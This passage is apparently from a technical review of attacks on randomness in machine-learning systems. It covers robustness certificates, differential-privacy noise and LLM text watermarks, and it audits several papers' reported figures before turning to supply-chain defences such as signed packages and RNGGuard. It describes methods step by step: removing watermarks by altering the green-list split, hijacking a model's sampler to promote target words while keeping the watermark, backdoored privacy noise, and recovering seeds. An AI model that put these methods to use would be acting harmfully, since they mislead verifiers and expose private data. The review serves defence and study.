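The mildest sign attack in the paper flips every fifth negative value to positive, so 60% of the noise is positive instead of 50%. This changes only one bit in 640 on average. The position attack changes many more bits, and the paper's description of changing a single bit in every 64 does not fit it.

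The attacks were tested on 500 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-110, an image-recognition network, using a noise level of σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. With untampered noise, the smoothed classifier classified 374 of the 500 images correctly.

| Attack | Certificates raised by more than half | Largest increase | Of the 374 correct answers, still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, every negative value | 28% | 81 times | 287 |
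| Sign, every fifth negative value | 9% | 18 times | 363 |
| Slice, every value | 26% | 41 times | 349 |
| Slice, every fifth value | 7% | 6 times | 369 |
| Position, strongest setting | 4% | 2 times | 361 |

The paper's headline figure, a misestimate of "up to 81 times", comes from a single image under the crudest attack. No radius in this experiment could exceed 0.80, so the image's radius without the attack must have been below 0.01. The vote without the attack barely favoured the winning class, with a lower bound of at most 51.6%. Dividing by such a small radius makes the ratio unstable. If the lower bound had been 52.1%, a difference that chance could easily produce, the ratio could not have exceeded about 61. Directly replacing the noise with positive values should have had the same effect, but it gave a maximum ratio of 76.

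The share of certificates raised by more than half is more informative. On a larger set of images, Cohen and colleagues found an adversarial example 17% of the time when they searched up to 1.5 times the certified radius, and 53% of the time at twice the radius. A certificate inflated by that much can therefore rule out adversarial examples that exist. Under the quietest attack, however, which halved every fifth slice number, 73% of the radii either fell or rose by less than a tenth.

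The strongest attack, the full sign attack, lowered the classifier's overall accuracy from 75% to 63%, which an operator who measures accuracy would probably notice. Dahiya and colleagues say that a naive defender could not detect any of the attacks by measuring accuracy, but this is convincing only for the milder ones.

### Which tests noticed

The paper's detailed results show that whether the randomness tests suggested by NIST detect the attack depends on the sample size, although its abstract says they "fail to detect" it. In samples of a million bits, three of the tests flagged every altered generator. One of these three counts ones and zeros. When the researchers flipped every fifth negative value, only 299 of 1,000 samples passed this test, while NIST expects at least 980 to pass.

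A million bits make 15,625 numbers of 64 bits each, and the attack changes the sign bit from 1 to 0 in a tenth of them. This removes about 1,560 ones, roughly three times the standard deviation of 500 expected by chance. In 100,000 bits, the attack removes only 156 ones, about one standard deviation, so most samples pass. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for this test, but a tester who used a sample near that minimum would miss the attack.

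The untampered Mersenne Twister failed most of the tests in all 1,000 samples, including the count of ones and zeros, probably because of a mistake in the set-up. Its output contains about as many ones as zeros, so it should pass that test. NumPy's version returns 32 bits at a time, and if the researchers' program padded each number to 64 bits with zeros, the padding would have caused failures. The paper calls the result good news because the Mersenne Twister isn't secure.

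Testing the finished noise is easier than testing the raw bits. Among 1,000 untampered noise values, 500 should be positive, give or take 16. The mildest sign attack raises that count to about 600. A certificate for one CIFAR-10 image uses more than 30 million noise values, so a deployer already has far more data than this check needs.

The slice attack keeps positive and negative values in balance, so detecting it needs a different test. The Shapiro-Wilk test, which compares a sample with a bell curve, gave a P-value of 0.045 for 5,000 values from the mildest version of the attack. This is above the usual threshold of 0.01, so the test missed it. Repeating tests on many samples worked better. Over 1,000 repetitions, five of the six bell-curve tests that Dahiya and colleagues tried detected every sign and slice attack with samples of 1,000 values or fewer. The sixth needed up to 10,000, and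 at 100,000 it also rejected the untampered generator. They recommend using a set of several such tests with about 100,000 values each. An attacker could still evade these tests with code that alters the noise only while the smoothing program is running.

A deployer can also test the certificate itself by attacking the model. If an attack succeeds inside the certified radius, the certificate is almost certainly false. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) includes such a check, but calls it a consistency check because attack size and the certified radius are measured differently. Finding no successful attack is weak evidence that the certificate is true, because a better attack might have worked.

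### Differential privacy and noisy training

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect what an organisation publishes. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be the randomised procedure that produces the published result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

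A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows for a small probability of failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a result that has a 10% chance of appearing without someone's record can have at most an 11.05% chance with it. An observer who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether that person was in the data.

For a simple count, adding random noise with a typical size of 1/ε is enough, which is about 10 at ε = 0.1. If a hospital publishes a noisy count of 10,008 patients, readers can't tell whether the true number is 10,000 or 10,001. But someone who knows that the noise was +7 can subtract it and get 10,001. For this person the procedure is no longer random. Each dataset leads to exactly one result, so no finite ε describes the protection that remains, however small the stated ε.

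Private training adds noise to gradients, the numbers that show how each example would change the model's weights. A common method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which at each step calculates a gradient for each example, shrinks any that exceed a set limit, and adds them up. It then adds bell-curve noise to the total, divides by the number of examples and updates the weights.

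Suppose a model has one weight and a step uses four people's examples, with gradients of 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, which add up to 1.6. If the noise is −2.3, the average is (1.6 − 2.3)/4 = −0.175. An attacker who sees this average and knows the noise can recover the total, 4 × (−0.175) + 2.3 = 1.6. If they also know that the first three gradients add up to 0.7, the fourth person's must be 0.9. Differential privacy is supposed to protect people even against an attacker who knows everyone else's data. An attacker who knows less gets only the total, but Prabhu and colleagues point to research on reconstructing training data from gradients.

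### Finding the noise by finding its seed

In Prabhu and colleagues' example, a participant in joint training guesses when the server started. The participant needs the noisy updates to the shared model, which they can get by comparing the models the server sends out in successive rounds, and needs to know how the server generates and scales the noise. They then have about ten million seeds to try. The seed goes up by a fixed amount each round, so finding it once reveals the noise for the whole training run.

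The attacker also has to recognise the right seed, for example by generating the noise for each candidate and measuring its correlation with the update. For a million weights, a wrong seed would typically give a correlation of about 0.001, and the highest from ten million wrong seeds would be about 0.005. The right seed would give a clearly higher correlation unless the noise was tiny compared with the rest of the update, in which case it would offer little privacy.

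Prabhu and colleagues describe this attack but did not run it. The search is still realistic, because *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020) reports a much larger one. That search targeted InstaHide, a scheme without differential privacy that hides training images by mixing them with others and randomly flipping the signs of their pixels. The software used NumPy's Mersenne Twister with one of 2³² seeds. Testing a seed took about 0.1 milliseconds, so one process could try them all in about five days. The researchers found the seed and undid the sign flips. At the same speed, the ten million seeds in the clock example would take about 17 minutes, although each test might take longer in joint training.

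An attacker may also be able to recover a generator's state from published results. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel and Leclerc, 2020) considered this risk for the 2020 US census. For each of roughly 8 million blocks, the Census Bureau planned to add noise to a table of about 1.2 million cells. Each cell counted people with a particular combination of characteristics, so almost all the true counts were zero. If the bureau published the noisy table, a cell known to be zero would contain only noise. The first version of the system used the Mersenne Twister and drew two outputs for each noise value. An attacker who could work backwards from 312 such cells to the raw outputs would have the 624 needed to copy the generator's state. They could check the result on one more cell, then remove the noise from the rest of the table. Garfinkel and Leclerc say the attack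 was not immediately practical, because it required reversing the calculation that turns raw outputs into noise. They still concluded that only CSPRNGs should be used for real private data.

### Secure generators in practice

Even a CSPRNG does not strictly satisfy the definition of differential privacy, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed. Garfinkel and Leclerc rely on a version of the definition that covers only attackers with realistic computing power, an assumption that ordinary encryption also depends on. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) objects that someone might eventually break the generator, ending the protection. For most deployers, this risk is remote compared with that of a seed taken from the clock.

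The census shows that switching to a secure generator can be difficult. The bureau estimated that it needed about 90 terabytes of random data. Its developers first tried reseeding the Mersenne Twister from the operating system before every draw, but this was too slow. They then assumed that Intel's version of Python took its random numbers from the processor's hardware generator, but found that it didn't. Another Intel library had flaws. In the end, they planned to use an AES-based CSPRNG, seeded with a mixture of bits from the operating system and the processor.

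They also worried that the servers in their cloud cluster might start with the same seed, because they all came from one master image. If two servers added identical noise to different tables, anyone could cancel the noise by subtracting one published table from the other, without knowing the seed.

Some researchers regenerate privacy noise on purpose. *DP-λCGD* (2026) describes a training method that cancels part of the noise from earlier steps to make the model more accurate. To save memory, it stores the generator's state and recomputes the old noise. The paper uses PyTorch's Philox generator and acknowledges that this "potentially weakens the privacy protection", but says that doing without a cryptographically secure generator is the de facto standard. *Local Differential Privacy for Physical Sensor Data and Sparse Recovery* (2017) presents removable noise as a feature, because a trusted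 party who holds the seeds can recover the original sensor readings. The stored state or seeds become as sensitive as the records the noise protects, though neither design is careless in itself.

### What privacy audits can see

Auditors test privacy software by running it many times on two datasets that differ only in whether they include one person's record. They try to guess from each result which dataset produced it. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a method that wrongly reports the record as present in 1% of the runs without it can correctly report it in at most 2.7% of the runs with it. If the auditors' method correctly reports it in 10% of those runs, the software does not meet its stated privacy guarantee.

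Prabhu and colleagues tried the auditing tool DeltaSiege on Opacus, PyTorch's privacy library, with and without a secure generator. They ran it ten times at each of six privacy settings and counted the runs that reported a violation.

| Protection against rounding attacks | Secure generator | Ordinary generator |
|---|---|---|
| On | 36 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| Off | 59 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The second row shows little, because the tool reported a violation in nearly every run with the secure generator and the count could hardly rise. The count could have risen in the first row, but it was slightly lower with the ordinary generator, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paper does not explain why DeltaSiege reported so many violations with both protections on, so some of them may be false alarms.

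The null result is expected, because this kind of audit compares how often different results occur, and an ordinary generator with a fresh seed produces noise with very nearly the right frequencies. Only someone who knows or guesses the seed can detect the fault in the noise. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) assumes that the auditor has no control over the randomness, and running such an audit more often would not help. An auditor could search for the seed as an attacker would, but reading the code to see where the seed comes from is usually quicker.

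Audits can find the fault that the rounding attacks in the table exploit. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (2026) explains how Ilya Mironov discovered the problem in 2012. Computers can represent only some fractions. When software converts them into noise and adds the noise to the true answer, some results are possible with one dataset but not with another. A single such result reveals which dataset was used, even if the attacker knows nothing about the seed. All four general-purpose privacy libraries that Mironov examined had the problem.

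*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) also reports many faults, found by auditing the inside of the software: 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. The audit tool records a run on one dataset and replays it on a second, with the generator in the same state and the noisy results held fixed. Any remaining difference in parts of the program that should not depend on private data reveals a leak. This works well for programming mistakes, but it does not test whether an outsider could guess the generator's state, because the tool sets that state itself.

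Gerolimetto Fabrello, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Randomness Quality in Differential Privacy Mechanisms*, ran an experiment on privacy noise similar to that of Dahiya and colleagues. They took bits from a quantum generator, altered one bit in every 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64, and used the result to produce a million noisy counts at a time with IBM's privacy library Diffprivlib. They could reliably detect the effect on the counts only when they altered about one bit in every 8 to 16. A CSPRNG and the unaltered quantum generator gave indistinguishable results, even though several of the researchers work for the company that makes the quantum generator.

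They also found that badly distorted noise does not always break the privacy guarantee. The noise clearly had the wrong shape whether they set one bit in every four to 1 or to 0, but only setting it to 0 pushed the measured privacy loss above the promised limit. These results are more reassuring about accidental faults in a generator than about deliberate ones, because the position of the altered bit depended on the data and not on what the bit would later control. Dahiya and colleagues changed far fewer bits but chose those that set the sign or size of the noise.

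### Biased noise and known noise

Robustness certificates and privacy guarantees depend on different properties of the noise. A certificate is false if the noise has the wrong distribution, even if nobody can predict it. A privacy guarantee can hold despite some errors in the distribution, but it fails if an attacker knows the noise values.

Knowing the noise in advance gives an attacker little power over a certificate if the image is fixed before the program draws the noise, because the 10,000 copies are still a fair sample. If the attacker can choose the image afterwards, they could adjust it until those copies give a misleading vote, so a fixed, public seed is a bad idea for a smoothing program.

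Choosing the seed gives the attacker somewhat more power. A certificate with 99.9% confidence can overstate the true radius about one time in a thousand, and an attacker could try seeds until they found such a case. With 10,000 copies per seed, a thousand attempts would take ten million runs of the classifier. The gain would usually be small. If the true p is 0.90, the vote share over 10,000 copies has a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points. Even the best of a million seeds would probably raise the share to no more than about 91.5%, whereas changing the noise itself can raise it to 100%.

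A CSPRNG with a secret seed keeps attackers from predicting privacy noise, but it doesn't keep them from altering the noise used for robustness certificates, because code that flips the sign of every fifth negative value works equally well on the output of AES. Dahiya and colleagues make this point about the step that converts raw random numbers into normally distributed ones, and argue that designers should protect that step too.

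*GPM* (2025) combines both kinds of failure. It describes the Gaussian pancake mechanism, a backdoored source of privacy noise that, like the planted weights of Goldwasser and colleagues, clusters around evenly spaced values along a secret direction. If these values are whole numbers and a published result measures 7.3 along that direction, someone who knows the direction can tell that the true answer's value along it ends in about 0.3. That may be enough to determine whether a person's record was in the data. To everyone else the noise looks like an ordinary bell curve, so the usual tests of the output do not reveal the backdoor. According to the paper, an attacker could hide such a mechanism in a closed-source privacy library.

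Recomputing the noise from an agreed seed would expose both this backdoor and the sign attack on certificates. Once a certificate is finished, an engineer can publish its seed so that anyone can check the noise. But with privacy noise, anyone who receives the seed for an audit can also remove the noise.

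## Tampering with text watermarks

A provider that watermarks its model's text must be able to reproduce some of the random choices behind that text months later, using only a secret key and the text itself.

### How a green-list watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known scheme. In its secret-key version, the software seeds a PRNG with the key and the last token or last few tokens, then uses it to put a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, often half, on the green list. The software then adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token. This multiplies each green token's probability by e^δ before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

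With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4. Suppose a model is equally likely to describe the weather as "grey" or "overcast", and only "grey" is green. The probability of "grey" rises from 0.5 to 7.4/8.4, or 0.88. After a different word, "overcast" may be the green one. If the model gives "4" a 99.9% probability after "2 + 2 =", it still writes "4" more than 99% of the time, even when "4" is the only token off the green list. The watermark therefore does little harm to text with only one right answer, but it is also hard to detect in such text.

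The detector, which needs the key and the text but not the model, calculates the share g of the n tokens that are green:

z = (g − γ)√n / √(γ(1 − γ))

If γ = 0.5, someone who doesn't know the lists uses green tokens about half the time, so z is near 0. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found an average of 159.5 green tokens in watermarked passages of 200 tokens, which gives a z of 8.4. They suggest a threshold of 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts should exceed. At that threshold they detected 98.4% of the watermarked passages, and missed mainly those in which the model had little choice of words.

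Repetition can distort the score. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a text that repeats "Barack Obama" 50 times gains 50 green tokens from a single coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each distinct pair of tokens only once.

### The split and the draw

The scheme uses random numbers twice at each step, first to split the vocabulary and then to draw the token. The detector has to repeat the split exactly, but it doesn't need to repeat the draw because the chosen token is already in the text. The server can therefore take the numbers for the draw from any reliable source.

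An attacker can remove the watermark by changing the split between green and red tokens during generation. The text still reads normally, but the detector's lists no longer match those the server used, so about half the tokens look green and the z-score falls to around 0. An engineer could cause the same failure by accident. Kirchenbauer and colleagues made their lists with PyTorch's random number generator, so a detector running on a CPU might fail to rebuild lists made on a GPU. An operator can catch both problems by regularly running the detector on the system's own output.

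Other watermarks leave the model's probabilities alone and use the key to generate the random numbers used to sample tokens. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes these as a separate family. If an attacker or a well-meaning engineer replaced those numbers with ones generated without the key, the watermark would disappear.

They place SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and Anthropic in Claude, in this second family, although it still uses ordinary random numbers to draw several candidate tokens. It then gives the candidates keyed values of 0 or 1 and holds a knockout tournament in which the higher value wins. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, and the key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0. In a single round with two candidates, "grey" wins unless both are "overcast", so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In other contexts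 the key gives "overcast" the higher value or gives both words the same value, so the average probability of "grey" over many contexts stays at 0.5. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random to the players, but someone who knows the digits can recognise them afterwards.

### Promoting words while keeping the watermark

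*Blind PRNG Hijacking*, by three of the SeedHijack researchers and a colleague, describes an attack meant to leave the watermark in place. The attacker wants chosen words, such as brand names or slanted financial terms, to appear more often in text that still verifies as the provider's. Unlike the token forcing described earlier, the attack only makes these words more likely.

At each step, the malicious code acts at random, with a probability of 0.3 in the main tests. If it acts and at least one target word is likely enough, it multiplies the target words' probabilities by 10 and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, a target word's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.34. In the key-aware mode, the attacker knows the watermark key and boosts only the target words that are green at that step. In the blind mode, the attacker boosts all the target words without knowing anything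 about the watermark.

The experiments covered three models (Qwen2-7B-Instruct and two medical models of similar size) and three watermarks: the green-list scheme; Unigram, a variant that uses one fixed split throughout; and DipMark, which is designed to preserve the model's average probabilities. Each test used three finance prompts, with 2,000 tokens of output per prompt. On Qwen2 with the green-list scheme, the key-aware attack reportedly raised the target words' share of the text from 22% to 62% and z from 22.99 to 55.61. Six detectors based on features such as perplexity, repetition and the mix of words raised no alarm.

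These target words can't have been mainly brand names, since the model used them for 22% of its tokens without any attack. The paper refers to high-frequency financial vocabulary. Because the code also skips any step where no target word is likely enough, the tests are little evidence of whether an attacker could promote a product the model would rarely mention.

The claim that nobody could detect the attack from the text is also doubtful. According to the paper, no detector reading exceeded 56% of its alarm threshold, but the repetition score was 0.254, or 85% of its threshold of 0.30. In a comparison test, text produced through prompt injection (instructions hidden in the model's input) scored only 0.042. An operator who compared word counts with those from earlier answers to similar prompts would probably notice that a group of common words appeared almost three times as often.

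### More than a compromised generator

The paper states that the attacker controls only the random numbers, but its algorithm also reads and rewrites the model's probabilities to promote target words. As with SeedHijack, an attacker who can do this does not need to tamper with the generator. The algorithm also fixes the generator's seed at 42, but the model would produce the target words just as often with untampered random numbers.

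An attacker who controlled only the random numbers could get a similar result by replacing them, for example by returning numbers in a target word's range more often than chance would. The experiments did not test this attack, so they are evidence only about a compromised sampler, not a compromised generator.

### Impossible scores

If every token is green and γ = 0.5, the formula for z reduces to √n. A text of 2,000 tokens can therefore score at most 44.7, but three of the six attack results for the green-list scheme are higher. The table shows the share of green tokens that some of the reported scores would require. The 6,000-token column is included in case the researchers pooled the three texts in each test.

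| Test with the green-list scheme | Reported z | Green share needed, 2,000 tokens | Green share needed, 6,000 tokens | Green share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, no attack | 22.99 | 76% | 65% | – |
| Qwen2, blind attack | 26.29 | 79% | 67% | – |
| Qwen2, key-aware attack | 55.61 | 112% | 86% | 78.9% |
| BioMistral, key-aware attack | 70.02 | 128% | 95% | – |
| Qwen2, key-aware attack with quantum generator | 21.65 | 74% | 64% | 46.0% |

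Pooling would make all these scores possible, but it would not reconcile them with the reported green shares. A share of 78.9% gives a z of 25.9 over 2,000 tokens and 44.8 over 6,000, and neither is close to 55.61. Pooling would also mislead readers if the researchers applied it only to the attacked texts, because tripling the length multiplies z by 1.73 even without an attack. Two unattacked baselines with stronger watermarks score 55.56 and 76.46, which are also above the limit for 2,000 tokens, so the error probably isn't confined to the attacked texts.

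Elsewhere, the paper reports a more believable rise in z for the same key-aware attack, from 22.03 to 25.55. This matches the reported green share almost exactly. It also fits the algorithm, which acts on at most 30% of the tokens. Even if all of those were green and the rest stayed 76% green, the total would be 83% and z about 29.5. The attack most likely strengthened the watermark by about a sixth, and the headline figure of 2.42 times is probably wrong.

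The two accounts differ even more for the blind attack. The paper measures survival by dividing z after the attack by z before it. For the same settings, its main text and its tables give different ratios:

| Mode | Survival in the text | Survival in the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Key-aware | 1.169 | 2.419 |
| Blind | 0.125 | 1.143 |

With a baseline z of about 22, a ratio of 0.125 gives a z below 3, so the text would fail verification at the usual threshold, while at a ratio of 1.143 it would pass easily. One sentence in the paper attributes the higher ratio to a more aggressive attack, with a boost of 50 and an activation rate of 0.7, but the notes to both tables list the milder settings. The paper also attributes the low ratio to chance, which can't plausibly explain a drop of 19 points in z.

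A rough calculation suggests that the blind attack would weaken the watermark without destroying it. If the boosted 30% of tokens were green only half the time and the others stayed 76% green, 68% of all tokens would be green and z would be about 16. The paper's theoretical argument predicts no change, but it assumes that an honest watermarked text contains only the share γ of green tokens, here 50%, and such a text would have no detectable watermark. The reported rise to 26.29 may come from repetition, if the detector counted every occurrence of a repeated word pair.

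All the survival ratios in the main table use the baseline from Qwen2 with the green-list scheme, even those for Unigram and the medical models. The results for other models and watermarks therefore do not show that the attack strengthens the signal there. Unigram, for example, might have scored much higher than 22.99 without any attack.

### The quantum generator test

The paper reports that a QRNG, a hardware generator based on quantum measurements, fully neutralises the attack. With the QRNG in place, z was 21.65, the green share 46.0% and the target words' share 37%. The first two figures contradict each other. A z of 21.65 indicates a strong watermark, but a green share of 46% is below the 50% expected by chance in text without one, and would give a z of about −3.6 for 2,000 tokens.

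The expected result depends on where the QRNG goes. If it supplies the numbers for the draw, the keyed split stays the same and the watermark works as before, but so should the attack, because the key-aware attacker calculates the green list from the key and the preceding text without predicting the generator's output. The target words' share suggests that this happened, at least in part. It remained two thirds above the natural rate of 22%, though the paper attributes the remaining excess to ordinary word frequency.

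If the QRNG supplies the split instead, neither the key-aware attacker nor the detector can work out which words are green. The detector would find a green share close to 50% and a z close to 0. The paper's deployment advice, to connect the QRNG to "the watermark seeding interface", would therefore disable the watermark if taken literally. A provider could store every split, but it would have to search through all those records to check a text of unknown origin. The natural role of a hardware generator in this scheme is to generate the secret key once.

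### Altered text that still verifies

Although its numbers are unreliable, *Blind PRNG Hijacking* is right that a verified watermark does not show that the content is unaltered. Editing watermarked text after generation is easier than compromising a server. For example, a passage of 200 tokens, 160 of them green, has a z-score of 8.5. Suppose someone changes three words, perhaps including "every day" to "every hour" in instructions for a medicine. If each green list depends on one preceding token, each change randomises the colour of the new token and the one after it. On average, the passage loses about two green tokens, and its z-score falls to 8.2.

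*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) credits this attack, known as piggyback spoofing, to Pang and colleagues. The attack exploits the watermark's ability to survive light editing, which designers want because the mark would otherwise be easy to remove.

In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose embedding two signals in the same text. The green list for the first depends on a single preceding token, so that signal survives most edits. The green list for the second depends on all the preceding text, so changing one word near the beginning changes every list after it. If the detector finds only the first signal, it reports tampering. When set to flag 1% of untouched texts, their scheme had a detection rate for tampering more than 66 percentage points higher than that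 of the best single-signal scheme they tested.

Checking the watermark for tampering would not expose a compromised sampler. If malicious code promotes a word during generation, the software calculates both watermark signals from text that already contains the word, so the detector would probably report the text as intact. The provider's log would also match what the customer received. Replaying the generation with clean software could reveal the change.

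An attacker who obtains the key can write a text without the model, choosing green words wherever the sense allows, and attribute it to the provider. Malicious code running on the server might read the key from memory, but an outsider would have to infer the lists of green words from the model's output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and lists that depend on one preceding token, there are 2.5 billion token pairs to classify, although an attacker could start with the common ones.

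Providers make limited claims about their marks. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a detected mark does not confirm where all the content came from, and that somebody may have modified the text after Claude processed it. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, add that a positive result does not establish who submitted, edited or endorsed a text.

### Marking duties in the European Union

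Watermarks matter legally because Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and Delbianco and colleagues note that systems already on the market had until 2 December. The article does not prescribe watermarks, but the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires them from its signatories, including for free-form text of more than 200 tokens. A watermark can be the only mark on such text, because plain text can't carry metadata. The European Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance and counted about 190 signatories by the end of July.

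Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a provider's watermark had stopped working. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key by repeatedly asking the model to choose one of four words after controlled text. The first ten set-ups detected no watermark in a model that Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test showed that the model's choices depended on the preceding text, but Desyatirikov had to call the planned verdict inconclusive because the model refused some versions of the prompt much more often than others. After Anthropic later added watermarks to two older models, a similar pattern appeared in one of them but not the other.

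Checking for the watermark with the key is more reliable, but Anthropic currently limits its detector to groups such as regulators, researchers and fact-checkers, and to some business customers. Even with the detector, a missing watermark does not necessarily mean tampering, because on six older Claude models the watermark may be unreliable if a user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k.

Of the two kinds of tampering, only disabling the split would threaten a provider's compliance with the duty to mark AI-generated text. If an attacker promoted certain words instead, the watermark would still correctly identify the text as AI-generated.

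## Software defences: signed packages, enforced policies and replay checks

Many of the attacks described so far start with a package that somebody altered on its way to the user. A first defence is therefore to check that the package is the one its developers released.

### What a signature covers

A publisher signs a package by computing a hash (a short fingerprint of the file's contents) and signing that hash. If an attacker changed one line of NumPy's generator, the hash would change and the signature would no longer match. A provenance record adds a signed statement of where the file came from. According to PyPI's documentation, each record on the index ties a file's hash to an identity, such as a particular automated workflow on GitHub. The records use a format from the open-source in-toto project, and publishers can sign them through Sigstore, a free service that also keeps a public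 log of signatures.

PyPI (2025) reported that only 17% of uploads in 2025 had a signed record. Among AI projects, ONNX, which maintains a common file format for models, publishes signed records with its releases, but none of the three files in version 0.33.0 of vLLM has one. If someone stole vLLM's upload token and published an altered version, the lack of a record would not alert users, because the genuine release has none either.

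Careful developers install from a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package a program needs. A newer standard for these files, pylock.toml, can also list each package's publisher. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* advises reviewers to be suspicious if an update to the file changes or removes a publisher. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*, neither pip nor the rival installer uv checks the listed publishers before installing, so reviewers have to do this themselves.

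Checking the publisher would not have stopped either of the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM. According to PyPI's incident report, the project began publishing through an approved workflow only after the March attack, so users had no earlier record to compare with the malicious release. The malicious October release came from the usual publisher, the company's own release system.

Developers can sign models too, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this for every machine learning pipeline. A signature on the weights would expose a tampered model, but it would not detect the attacks on samplers and noise, because they don't change the weights.

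### Genuine records for malicious packages

SLSA (2026), a project that grades build systems by how well they resist tampering, analysed a case in which 84 malicious files had valid provenance records. In May 2026 an attacker proposed a code change to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's privileges before anyone had approved it. The code planted altered files in a cache that the release workflow later used. There, the code read the publishing credential from memory and published the malicious packages. The worm then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

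The records correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow as the source of the packages. The records met SLSA's Level 2, which requires a hosted build service that signs its records. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot influence another or reach the signing credentials, which SLSA says would have blocked the attacker's route. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours.

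A separate organisation can also rebuild a package from the public source code. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file, any difference between the rebuilt and published packages points to tampering. A rebuild would probably have exposed the malware in the October release of LiteLLM, since Singh found no trace of it in the public repository.

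None of these measures helps if the fault is in the source code. Rebuilding Juniper's firewall software, for example, would have reproduced the altered constant. Prabhu and colleagues note that in-toto and Sigstore do not protect users from insecure code that the framework's own developers wrote, by accident or on purpose. SLSA's newer rules for source code can record whether a second person reviewed each change. That makes it harder for one person to add a flaw unnoticed, but the reviewer still has to recognise a bad constant or seed.

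### Waiting before installing

Some developers now refuse to install any version less than a few days old. In March, users downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. PyPI's engineers estimate that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version. A three-day delay would have protected these users, and again in October. However, it also delays security fixes unless the developer lets them through separately.

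A delay works only if somebody else notices the attack before the delay ends. The first report of the March malware came 79 minutes after the upload, but InfoQ (2026) points out that a seven-day wait would not have stopped the xz Utils backdoor. Tampered random numbers would probably be closer to the xz case, because a generator that flips every fifth negative value makes no network connections and causes no crashes.

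Attackers can also target old releases that people already trust. PyPI now limits this by refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old, as *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days* reports. A lock file with hashes gives similar protection, since the installer rejects any file whose hash is not listed.

### A secure generator with a secret seed

A CSPRNG with a long, secret seed protects against guessable seeds and insecure algorithms. An attacker testing a billion seeds per second would try all ten million possible clock seeds in TensorFlow Federated in a hundredth of a second. Trying every 128-bit seed at that speed would take about 10²² years.

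This stops outsiders from predicting the numbers, but it doesn't stop a hook from replacing them. Code running in the same process may also be able to read the seed from memory and so predict the numbers.

### How RNGGuard enforces better generators

Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that brings secure generators to programs whose developers did not choose them. The researchers considered fixing each framework instead, but thought that its developers might lack the time and that a separate secure version would be a burden to maintain.

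RNGGuard first analyses the framework's source code. It starts from PyTorch's basic random functions, which engineers identify partly by hand, and traces every function that calls them. It checks whether each of these draws from the right distribution and uses a safely seeded generator. When the program runs, RNGGuard has to load before PyTorch, and it then replaces the basic functions with its own versions. If a program calls one of these without naming a generator, RNGGuard supplies one seeded by the operating system, and for privacy noise it supplies a CSPRNG. Functions that call the basic ones get the better numbers without any change to their own code.

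RNGGuard is useful against weak defaults. In FedML-AI, for example, users cannot change the insecure generator that produces the privacy noise without editing the source code, but RNGGuard replaced it and the software still passed its tests. However, developers who fix PyTorch's global seed would probably no longer get repeatable results, because RNGGuard would supply a generator with a fresh seed.

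RNGGuard's static mode enforces these rules. Its dynamic mode also runs statistical tests on the random numbers during training. Prabhu and colleagues timed one epoch (a full pass through the training data) of training a small image classifier.

| Mode | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| Without RNGGuard | 15 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Static | 22 seconds | 16.5% slower |
| Dynamic | 132 seconds | 571 seconds |
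| Dynamic, without pausing training for the tests | – | 374 seconds |
| Dynamic, without pausing, testing every tenth sequence | – | 108 seconds |

The paper gives the overhead of dynamic mode in private training as 650%, but an increase from 55 to 571 seconds is about 940%. Even the fastest version of the tests nearly doubles the training time. It uses a count to select every tenth sequence for testing, so an attacker who knew the count could tamper with the other nine.

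### What a test on 100 numbers can detect

RNGGuard tests 100 numbers at a time and warns if the P-value is below 0.01. For continuous values it uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of values below each point and the share expected there. With 100 values, a gap above about 0.16 triggers a warning.

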